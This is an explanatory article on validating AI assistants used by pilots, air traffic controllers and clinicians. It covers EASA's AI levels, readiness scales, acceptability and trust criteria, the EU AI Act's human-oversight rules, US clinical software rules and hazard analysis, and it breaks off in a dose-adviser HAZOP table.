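# Validating AI assistants used by people in safety-critical work

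## AI assistants, the people who use them, and what validation means

An AI assistant in safety-critical work is a system that gives human operators information, warnings, advice or proposed actions as they work. The operator, such as a pilot, air traffic controller or clinician, stays wholly or partly in charge. A cockpit assistant can help a pilot recover after a startling event. A tower assistant can propose to a controller the order in which aircraft should use a runway. A clinical tool can point out signs of disease in a photograph of a patient's retina.

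In each case somebody has to respond to the output, which complicates testing. A developer can run the eye tool on thousands of stored photographs and count its mistakes. But how a startled pilot responds to an on-screen suggestion while an alarm is sounding depends on the pilot as much as on the software. Regulators and researchers have built assessment frameworks to examine the user and the software together.

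Researchers usually study the human-AI team, meaning one or more operators and the assistant, treated as a single unit doing one task. They use the term loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers and found five distinct kinds of team, including "AI Assistant". In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance photography mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one kind of team to another, so an experiment on a different kind of team is weak evidence about an assistant.

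The team is part of a larger sociotechnical system, which consists of the assistant and the people, procedures, other equipment, organisation and working conditions around it. For the tower assistant, this includes the radar display, the pilots on the radio, the weather, and the rule about who may change a landing order. European air traffic law already defines a system this broadly, since its term "functional system" covers procedures and human resources as well as equipment. By contrast, the usual engineering definition for systems on board an aircraft mentions only interrelated items that perform a function.

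### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users and the operation need, in the conditions where they will use it. Certification is a legal act. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) defines it as an authority's recognition that a product, service, person or organisation complies with requirements and standards. Verification and validation provide evidence to support certification, but neither is itself certification.

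A medical case shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recounts a 2020 study by Beede and colleagues of a deep-learning system that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Under controlled conditions the system was about as accurate as human specialists. In working clinics in Thailand it proved unusable because of several conditions in and around the clinics that were discovered only in the field. The system would still have met a specification that asked only for specialist-level accuracy on test images. Beede and colleagues noted that developers were not required to evaluate such systems in real settings, and that few did. They recommended field research before and alongside the technical tests.

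The National Academies contrast this with a 2021 study by Singer and colleagues of clinical support tools that succeeded. Developers and clinicians had exchanged ideas throughout the work, and those exchanges had shaped the tools. Two cases do not prove that early contact with users separates success from failure, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the same idea. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA expects applicants to involve end-user representatives from planning through to approval, and to document that they did.

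### The EASA AI levels

How closely an assessment must examine the operator depends on what the operator still does. EASA sorts AI-based systems on a scale from 1A, where a person decides everything, to 3B, where there is no human operator. The scale draws on a 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues that divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. EASA classifies a system by which of these functions it supports or performs and how much authority the person keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval.

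The table combines EASA's definitions with the descriptions that Stroeve and colleagues give of each level.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The person, using information that the system gathers or analyses | The person, sometimes with technical support | The person has full authority; the system makes no decisions |
| 1B, human assistance | The person, with the system's support in choosing among options | The person, sometimes with technical support | The person has full authority and can reject any suggestion |
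| 2A, human-AI cooperation | The person, or the system under the person's direction | The system | The person, at any time, for every decision and action |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | The person and the system share decisions; the system makes some of them on its own | The system and the person, each for their current tasks | The person, at any time, though with only partial authority over decisions |
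| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | The system | The system | The person, for selected decisions and actions, after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | The system | The system | Nobody |

In its examples, EASA classes software that sorts incoming information or predicts how a situation will develop as 1A. Software that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is 1B. An automatic landing system that decides to continue the landing is 2A, provided that the pilot can still break off the landing and go around.

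A Level 2B system is closer to a colleague. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that communicates with the pilot in natural language in an aircraft with a reduced crew. At 2A, the division of tasks follows a preset pattern, while at 2B the pilot and the system can redivide the tasks during the flight. For example, the pilot might handle the aircraft's attitude during a descent while the system manages its speed, and they might later exchange some of that work.

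A system receives a single level, based on the highest capability it offers, and keeps that level whatever it is doing at a given moment. In doubtful cases the applicant has to assume the higher level. The classification depends on the high-level task that the person and the system perform together. EASA warns against classifying a system by its smallest internal functions, because some of them run unsupervised by design and could make a system that only gives advice look autonomous.

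A system stops being an assistant between EASA's Levels 2B and 3A. Up to Level 2B, the operator can intervene in every decision or action and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3A, the system has full authority to decide and act, and the operator steps in only when safety or security requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who watches over a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. EASA regards existing accountability arrangements as adequate through Level 2 and expects to need new ones for Level 3.

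This boundary depends on what the design allows the operator to do, which may be more than the operator can do in practice. A controller may have the right to reverse every action but lack the time or information to do so. EASA (2026), in a paper for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, concedes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery. An AI level therefore describes an intended division of work, and validation is needed to establish whether people can carry out their share.

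The scale is still changing at both ends. The same paper adds a Level 0 for automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision. Such a system has no operator to assist. EASA (2026) released draft guidance for comment in June. It covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human is remote or absent.

### Readiness levels

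An AI level doesn't show how far along a project is. Developers use two nine-step scales for that. Technology readiness levels, which originated at NASA, describe how mature a technology is. Human readiness levels, which come from a 2021 standard of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describe how ready a technology is for its intended users in the setting where they will use it. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the society wrote the standard because many development programmes had neglected well-established methods for fitting systems to people.

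The two scales run in parallel. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research. Level 4 requires components that work in a laboratory on the technology scale, and modelling and tests of people on parts of the task on the human scale. At level 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, and the developers have demonstrated a mature design for its users in a realistic simulation or the actual environment. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests with representative users operating it, and a certifying authority normally gives its approval. At level 9, the system is in successful service, with continued monitoring of how people and the system perform together.

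Suppose that an assistant is at technology level 7 and human level 4. A prototype is running in the operational environment, but tests with people have covered only parts of the job. By this stage the team has probably settled the software and the interface and spent much of the money. If controllers then ignore the advice whenever traffic is heavy, the team may have to redesign the assistant. The standard treats a gap between the scales as a risk to the programme, which varies with the size of the gap and the phase of development. The Thai eye-screening system looks in hindsight like such a case, because its developers had built a capable detector before they knew how the clinics worked.

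Aviation has not moved far up either scale. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues placed AI for the cockpit and the air traffic control room at technology levels 1 to 6, meaning it is in research and development, not in live operation. Most knowledge about validating aviation assistants therefore comes from prototypes and simulators.

### HAIKU, HUCAN and the four assessment domains

Many of those prototypes came out of HAIKU, a European Union research project that ran from 2022 to 2025 and whose name abbreviates "Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety". Its starting questions, as the European Commission's research database records them in CORDIS's *AI Digital Assistants for aviation safety*, were what relationship between human and AI suits each application, what it takes for the AI to be explainable and so trustworthy, and how people can best teach it. The project's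 progress report, CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, counts 15 partners and lists six use cases:

- a cockpit assistant for pilots in events that provoke a startle response
- a cockpit assistant for planning and replanning routes
- an assistant for the coordinator of urban air traffic, such as air taxis
- an assistant for controllers in towers and remote towers, which takes on routine and repetitive tasks for approaching aircraft
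- an assistant that analyses data to improve safety at airports
- an airport assistant that monitors conditions in which infectious diseases spread indoors

The variety was useful for writing a general method of assessment, since an assistant for startled pilots and an airport infection monitor have little in common. By February 2024 the project had held a first validation session for all six. It had also built one framework covering safety, human performance, security and liability, and had used it on the startle assistant and the infection monitor.

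The four main assessment domains, which assessors judge separately, are safety, human performance, security and liability. Safety covers how work with the assistant could lead to an accident, how likely that is, and how bad the result would be. Human performance, which many sources call human factors, covers how well people do the work with the assistant, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and their trust in the advice. Security covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the data the system learns from. Liability covers who is legally responsible when something goes wrong, and whether the law will protect an operator who made an honest and reasonable judgement about whether to follow the advice.

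A second European project, HUCAN, started from the question of how an authority could approve highly automated systems in air traffic management. Stroeve and colleagues developed their framework in that project. It expands the four domains to ten by adding resilience, accountability, responsibility, efficiency, societal sustainability, and environmental sustainability, and places all ten in a repeating cycle of assessment and redesign. Their worked example is a HAIKU assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft.

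### Why the accuracy of the AI does not settle the matter

Both projects drew on older human factors research. In "Ironies of automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what is left for the operator of an automated industrial process. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, even though they may have thought people unreliable. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and they lose skills they no longer practise once the process is automated. Yet operators tend to take over in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

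Bainbridge was writing about control systems that ran a process by themselves, whereas an operator with a level 1B assistant still makes every decision and so keeps some practice. But the argument also applies to checking advice, because an assistant that is nearly always right gives its user little reason to look for mistakes and few mistakes to learn from. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, has added what she calls ironies of AI, two of which Stroeve and colleagues cite. The first is that as an AI becomes more intelligent, it becomes harder to understand, so people are less able to tell what its limits are and when to use it. The second is that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far they can trust it.

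Simple arithmetic shows what this does to a measurement of accuracy. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the assistant is right. Let *c* be the share of its wrong advice that the operator notices and corrects, and *r* the share of its right advice that the operator rejects in favour of something wrong. The share of cases that the team gets right is then

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A test of the AI alone measures only *a*. In an invented example, an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an alert operator corrects eight of the ten errors and never rejects good advice, so the team gets 98 cases right. A better assistant is right in 97 cases out of 100, but its user has come to rely on it and corrects only one error in ten. That team gets 97.3 cases right, slightly fewer than the first team, even though the AI is seven points better. If the same user also rejects one piece of good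 advice in twenty, the team gets only about 92.5 cases right, fewer than the AI would alone.

In the formula, *c* need not fall when *a* rises. Good training or a well-designed display may keep people alert, and a large enough gain in accuracy will outweigh some loss of vigilance. Researchers study how far *c* and *r* move in practice by deliberately giving people wrong advice and seeing what they do with it.

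Even the accuracy of the whole team is not enough to judge safety, because a count of right and wrong answers gives every error the same weight. A poor landing order may delay flights by a few minutes, but the same kind of error may bring two aircraft too close together if the weather is bad and the controller is busy with something else. Stroeve and colleagues make the general point that the effect of an AI-based system on safety depends on how it interacts with other equipment, with people following procedures, and with the conditions of the day, so safety is not an intrinsic property of the system.

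## What makes an assistant acceptable, trustworthy or compliant

An assistant is acceptable if it performs well enough by a criterion chosen for the purpose, trustworthy if it has properties that would justify relying on it, and compliant if it meets the legal requirements in force. An assistant can meet one of these standards and fail another, although people often use the words interchangeably.

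The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reviewed two prototypes from SafeTeam, a European research project on digital assistants for aviation, for the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025). One forecasts how complex the traffic in an area will become, so that air traffic controllers can plan ahead. National authorities have no dedicated certification route for such a tool, because it only advises. The organisation that runs the air traffic service would validate and approve it under its own safety management system, perhaps after some delay while it worked out how to justify approval. The tool might therefore become compliant without a certification authority assessing it. Yet the reviewers found that it could not detect when its forecasts were getting worse and did not show how uncertain they were. Controllers would have had little basis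 for relying on it.

The other prototype warns the pilots of an Airbus A320 that their approach is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high for a safe landing. Pilots in focus groups said that they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it. The warning was a line of text with no advice on what to do. The reviewers also found gaps in the tool's data, but even with perfect data it would have given pilots a warning they saw little need for.

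### Acceptance and acceptability

The pilots' answer concerns acceptance, which is the willingness of users or the public to have an assistant in use. Acceptability is a judgement that the assistant's performance meets a criterion. The two can differ, since controllers may like an assistant whose mistakes they don't notice, and pilots may dislike a warning that would save lives. Stroeve and colleagues grade acceptability on three levels. "Acceptable" means good performance, "unacceptable" means insufficient performance, and "tolerable" means middling performance that assessors may put up with because of what the design gains in another assessment domain.

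*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey of people who work in aviation. The survey ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and received 231 valid responses. Respondents read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated each from 1 to 7 on comfort (feeling relaxed and free from negative thoughts), trust (believing that something is safe and reliable) and acceptance (being able to agree to it and approve it). The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28.

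In the lowest-scoring scenario, an AI took over a controller's role, with the risk that the controller's skills would fade. Respondents' comfort with it averaged only 3.62. They were convinced that they could not recover the situation by hand if the technology failed, an argument Bainbridge made in 1983. The next lowest, with an overall score of 4.18, was a system that monitors a pilot's physiological data to judge workload. Respondents gave 4.46 to a system that could start a go-around (break off a landing and climb away) on its own. They were most at ease with an AI that allocates airport terminals to airlines (4.88), a task with no direct link to safety.

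Although the averages do not show it, 171 of the 231 respondents (74 per cent) rejected at least one scenario, giving it an acceptance rating of 3 or less. EASA asked them why and sorted their answers into 2,395 items. About 30 per cent of the items concerned the AI system itself, including its performance, and 28 per cent concerned its effects on people, such as threats to their jobs or a sense of intrusion. Another 11 per cent concerned the use of personal data, and only 6 per cent were explicitly about aviation safety. Some worries about performance are surely also about safety, but a convincing safety demonstration would still leave many of these objections unanswered.

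The sample limits conclusions about pilots and controllers in general. EASA circulated the survey through its own AI community and online, and opened it only to professionals with some link to AI. Three quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI-based systems, and a similar share were senior staff. They also rated imagined situations, whereas the pilots in SafeTeam's focus groups discussed a particular tool.

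There is even less evidence about passengers. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (July 2026) reported that EASA was preparing a large public survey. It would cover how far people accept systems that make recommendations or decisions, and whether they think operators must be able to intervene at any moment. The UK CAA's *Strategy for AI Survey 2024* drew 327 responses from 33 countries, but the respondents were stakeholders with an interest in regulation, commenting on the authority's proposed principles.

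### Absolute and relative criteria

Assessors need a criterion for acceptability, and they can choose between two kinds. An absolute criterion sets a fixed limit on risk, often written as a risk matrix that plots how bad an outcome is against how often it may happen. The matrix below simplifies the long-standing European guidance on equipment failures in large aeroplanes. Its columns give the average frequency per flight hour.

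| Effect of the failure | More often than 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 10 million | Up to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins or much more work | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
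| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

That guidance was written for equipment, but an assistant's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Suppose an assistant wrongly advises pilots to continue an unstable approach once in 10,000 flight hours, and assessors class the effect of following the advice as major. The limit for a major effect is once in 100,000 hours, so the assistant meets it only if pilots reject the bad advice at least nine times in ten. If they reject it two times in three, the harmful event occurs about once in 30,000 hours and the same software becomes unacceptable. One respondent to EASA's survey proposed avoiding this difficulty by giving AI only roles in which a failure would have a minor effect or none.

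A relative criterion compares how the operation runs with the assistant to how it runs today. EASA has this kind of criterion in mind when it says it expects its proposed AI rules to maintain the current level of safety.

The choice can reverse the verdict. Imagine a busy airport that has four dangerous runway conflicts per million take-offs and landings, and would have three with a new assistant. By a relative criterion the assistant passes, since it removes a quarter of the conflicts. If the authority has set an absolute limit of two per million, the assistant fails. At a quieter airport the present rate is 0.5 per million, and the assistant would raise it to 1. There it meets the absolute limit comfortably and fails the relative criterion, because it doubles the risk. (All these figures are invented.)

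Relative criteria are easier to test than absolute ones. Researchers can have controllers handle the same simulated traffic with and without the assistant and compare the results. Directly testing a limit of one occurrence in a billion hours is impractical, because supporting it with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a single occurrence. But simulator comparisons mostly count small events, such as late instructions, and these indicate accident risk only if accidents rise and fall with them. The result also depends on which conditions are used to represent today's operation. An assistant may look better when compared with an understaffed tower on a foggy morning than with the same tower on an ordinary day.

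Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers European air traffic services, uses both sorts. A provider that changes its system must either set criteria which predict that the service will be as safe as before or justify the loss of safety. The change as a whole must also not create an unacceptable risk. The assistant at the busy airport would therefore still have to bring the risk below the fixed limit, however much it improved on present safety.

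### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system for a particular use. An assistant may be trustworthy for planning traffic an hour ahead but not for resolving a conflict in the next minute. Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires or by observing users, but a high score shows only that people are willing to rely on the assistant. The scores in EASA's survey could hardly be evidence of trustworthiness, because the systems it covered did not exist.

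Pilots' organisations ask for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), covers this topic. Raising trust makes sense only when people trust an assistant too little.

European regulators took their account of trustworthiness from voluntary ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had set up. The table traces the guidelines' seven requirements into the EU's AI Act and EASA's work. The last column draws partly on Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which link EASA's ethics objectives to articles of the Act.

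| 2019 requirement | Closest binding requirement in the AI Act | Where EASA takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight | Human factors guidance; objectives on loss of skills and gaps in competence |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9, risk management; Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | AI assurance and safety risk mitigation |
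| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, data governance | Data management; an objective on personal data |
| Transparency | Article 13, information for those who deploy the system | Explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, examination of data for bias | An objective on unfair bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None among the high-risk requirements | Objectives on societal and environmental impact |
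| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, documentation and record-keeping | Records that authorities and investigators can trace |

The match is rough because accountability in the 2019 sense included independent audits and redress for people harmed by a system, and the articles on documentation cover only part of that. One change in the last column is important for assistants. EASA used to treat overreliance (following the assistant's advice when it is wrong) under ethics. Waller's slides show EASA moving it to human factors, where assessors have established methods for measuring what people do.

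### The AI Act and its route into aviation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. It can also be high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and existing EU safety law covers the product and requires an independent body to assess it. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives transport infrastructure and robot-assisted surgery as settings where AI safety components are high-risk.

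The developer of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation and make the system keep records. The system must come with information its users can understand, allow human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 14, on human oversight, bears most directly on assistants. Its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

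- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The article sets no figure for how often they must succeed.

The Act applies to aviation through aviation's own safety law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, so that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. The same wording applies to airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Act therefore places a duty on those who write aviation rules, and the maker of a cockpit assistant will have to follow Article 14 in whatever form those rules give it. The phrase "taken into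 account" leaves the rule-writers some freedom to adapt the requirements to aviation.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products under existing safety law, including aviation, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The amendment also changed the aviation regulation, but a commentary on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* calls that change a technical correction. For a cockpit or tower assistant, the date when aviation's own rules take effect matters more than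 the August 2028 date.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. The law presumes that a system which conforms to these technical standards meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management in organisations that provide AI, and were still working on the rest.

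### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

EASA had started before the Act existed. Its guidance of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, runs to 283 pages and consists largely of objectives, with "anticipated means of compliance" that suggest how an applicant might meet them. The guidance has four parts:

- *Trustworthiness analysis* describes the system, assigns its EASA AI level and assesses safety, security and ethics.
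- *AI assurance* covers the data, the learning process and the evidence that the model works on cases it has not seen.
- *Human factors* covers explanations for the operator and the division of work between operator and system.
- *Safety risk mitigation* deals with the risk that remains because nobody can fully inspect how a learned model reaches its output.

According to the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the earlier version had no separate part for human factors.

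The guidance is not law, but authorities can make it binding on individual projects through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a product whose features the existing specifications do not cover. The UK CAA's document argues that the specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for machine learning. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its first two papers on AI through special conditions.

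EASA plans to replace these case-by-case arrangements with general rules. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to the licensing of controllers. On 10 November 2025 EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A second proposal will attach the specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation.

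In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the requirements for an AI system will grow with its authority and its effect on safety. An organisation will have to define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that its data represent those conditions, set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. At first EASA will limit how critical to safety an AI system may be. It will also forbid systems that keep learning in operation, so an assistant that does this could perform well in every trial and still not comply.

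The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this approach. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that might grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. A Level 2B system, which makes some decisions on its own, could therefore comply with EASA's rules and still be unacceptable to the association. The dispute may have no practical effect for a while. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035.

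The first proposal was still not final by the autumn of 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. Comments on the June draft of the guidance were due by 12 August. An applicant who wants to be found compliant therefore has to work with the existing aviation rules, any special condition that the authority writes, and a reasonable guess at what the final specifications will contain.

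EASA told Asian and Pacific authorities that the effort needed to qualify a software tool that aviation organisations use in their work should depend on whether anybody checks its output. If somebody verifies the output fully and independently, the tool may need no formal qualification. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The principle is sensible, but it depends heavily on the check being real, and a controller who glances at a proposal and clicks "accept" has not verified it independently.

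### Turning an objective into a test

Article 14 requires that the person in charge can disregard or override the output. Assessors can't test this requirement as written because it specifies no task or success rate. For the assistant that advises pilots whether to continue an approach, they first have to specify that its overseers are airline pilots qualified on the aircraft. They then identify the output that could do harm, which is advice to continue an unstable approach, and decide what counts as a successful override. They might require the crew to start a go-around before the aircraft descends below 500 feet.

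The required rate of success can come from the risk matrix. With wrong advice once in 10,000 hours and a limit of once in 100,000, crews have to reject it nine times in ten. The requirement then becomes:

> When the assistant wrongly advises continuing an unstable approach in a realistic simulation, crews of qualified airline pilots start a go-around above 500 feet in at least 90 per cent of cases.

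This statement can turn out to be false, and it determines how large the test must be. If crews succeeded only 90 per cent of the time, the chance of *n* crews in a row succeeding would be 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 29. So 29 crews without a failure would support the statement with 95 per cent confidence. If one crew fails, the test needs 46 crews in total. Each crew should meet the bad advice only once, because pilots who have just caught the assistant in an error will watch more closely for the next one.

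Passing would not settle other parts of Article 14, such as whether pilots understand the assistant's limits. Each part needs its own statement. The figures are only as reliable as the estimate of how often the advice is wrong.

### The American rule for clinical software

US regulation of clinical decision support software depends on whether users can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. And the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

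A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion may qualify for the exemption from medical device regulation. A program that finds disease in photographs of the retina does not, because it analyses images. In its 2022 guidance, which it has since revised, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because people under time pressure are more inclined to accept what software suggests.

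EU and US law both rely on a person checking the software's output. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to provide for human oversight. In the US, software can be exempt from medical device regulation if clinicians are able to review the reasons for its recommendations, and the FDA then requires no evidence before sale that they actually do so. An exempt program can therefore be fully compliant even if nobody has tested it with clinicians.

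### The charge of box-ticking

Critics of such rules fear that developers will produce documents to satisfy a list and learn little about their assistant. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who test people working with AI, criticises Article 14 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework for calling for human oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. In the researchers' own experiments, misleading predictions made nurses' judgements much worse, and the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, so a stop button and a paragraph in the manual would not have helped them. The first harmonised standard also gives the criticism some support, because it covers how an organisation manages quality, which an organisation can do well on paper while learning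 little about its assistant. EASA also warns against treating the themes of its framework as "separate checklists".

Defenders of objectives reply that objectives force developers to produce evidence nobody would otherwise have asked for. In the SafeTeam Consortium's case, the CAA's reviewers looked at the traffic forecasting tool from a regulator's point of view and found that a check on declining accuracy and a measure of uncertainty were missing. An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed neither gap. Because the review ran alongside development, the developers could still act on some of the recommendations.

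The reply is convincing where an objective requires a result that could have been bad, as in the go-around test, but weak where a document is enough. Article 14 can be read as requiring either, so much depends on what the authority asks. EASA suggests that other authorities ask, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, which an applicant can hardly answer without watching people do the work.

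## Safety: how dangerous failures are found and estimated

Stroeve and colleagues argue that safety is not an intrinsic property of the AI, because whether an assistant's error harms anyone depends on whether someone catches it. For example, a program that advises hospital doctors on medication doses might propose ten times the right amount of a drug. If a pharmacist notices, the patient gets the correct dose a little later, but otherwise the patient may die.

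Sound advice can also fail to prevent an accident. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilots of one aircraft had followed an instruction from air traffic control that conflicted with the advice of their collision avoidance system.

### Advice that somebody always checks

The argument holds even for an assistant whose advice somebody always checks. Suppose a pharmacist recalculates every proposed dose from the patient's original records and never makes a mistake. No wrong dose then reaches a patient, however often the assistant errs, so the ward's safety comes from the pharmacist.

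Real checks are imperfect. The pharmacist may read the patient's weight from the same faulty record as the assistant and arrive at the same wrong dose. If the assistant fails to warn that two drugs interact, the pharmacist has no advice to check. In an emergency, checking may delay a drug that the patient needs at once. The assistant's accuracy therefore still matters. If the pharmacist keeps missing the same share of its errors, halving the number of errors also halves the harm they cause.

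Some safety proofs assume that the person always responds to the assistant. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a software co-pilot that compares three position sensors and warns the pilot if one seems unreliable. They proved mathematically that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees with the warning, but the pilot in their model answers every warning. They note that engineers cannot impose requirements on a human as they can on a component, and leave late and missed responses to future work.

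*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pennsylvania State University simulation that illustrates what that assumption leaves out. The simulation covered a day of drone deliveries, with five vehicles and 60 flights. One vehicle had a failing battery, and the researchers varied who received which information and when they checked it. No arrangement detected the battery problem perfectly. Checking also added to the workload, and people with a heavy workload put it off until it was too late. Neogi and colleagues conclude that a pilot may not count as a safeguard if they have too little time to respond, cannot keep track of the situation, or have lost the necessary skills.

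### Learning assurance

EASA has a separate process, called learning assurance, for examining the AI component. The applicant first defines the conditions in which the model must work, then shows that the data cover those conditions and are correctly labelled. Developers keep separate data for training, tuning and final testing. They document how they trained the model, test whether small disturbances in the input disrupt the output, and confirm that the model still performs properly on the equipment that will run it in service.

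A central aim is generalisation, meaning that the model performs well on cases outside its training data. Developers can put a number on this. If they test a finished model on *n* new cases, drawn independently from the conditions of use, a standard statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95 per cent confidence:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 test cases, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The guarantee no longer holds if the cases in actual use differ from the test cases, for example when a hospital starts using a model tested on adults for children.

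Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover only the doses the model proposes, not whether doctors notice a wrong one or what happens if a blood test reaches the assistant late. Learning assurance therefore cannot replace an analysis of the whole operation, but it supplies the error rate that analysis needs.

### HAZOP and failure mode analysis

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group of specialists works through an operation step by step and asks how each step could deviate from what the designers intended. The group typically includes the system's designer, an engineer, an operator and a human factors expert. As Stroeve and colleagues describe it, the group uses a list of guidewords to prompt discussion: "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of", "sooner", "later" and sometimes others, such as "other than". For each deviation, the group records the causes,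 the consequences, the signs that would reveal it, the existing defences, and any recommendations.

For the dose adviser, a group might start with the step in which the assistant shows a proposed dose to the doctor. Part of its record could look like this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No dose appears | A laboratory result is missing | The doctor works out the dose by hand, under time pressure | The empty field is easy to see |
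| More | The dose is too high | Somebody entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms | The patient receives about 2.2 times the right amount | The pharmacist checks the prescription |
| Other than | The dose is for another patient | The doctor has two records open | The patient receives an unsuitable dose | The patient's name appears beside the dose |
| Later | The dose appears after the doctor has prescribed | The network is slow | The doctor prescribes twice | The nurse sees both orders on the drug chart |

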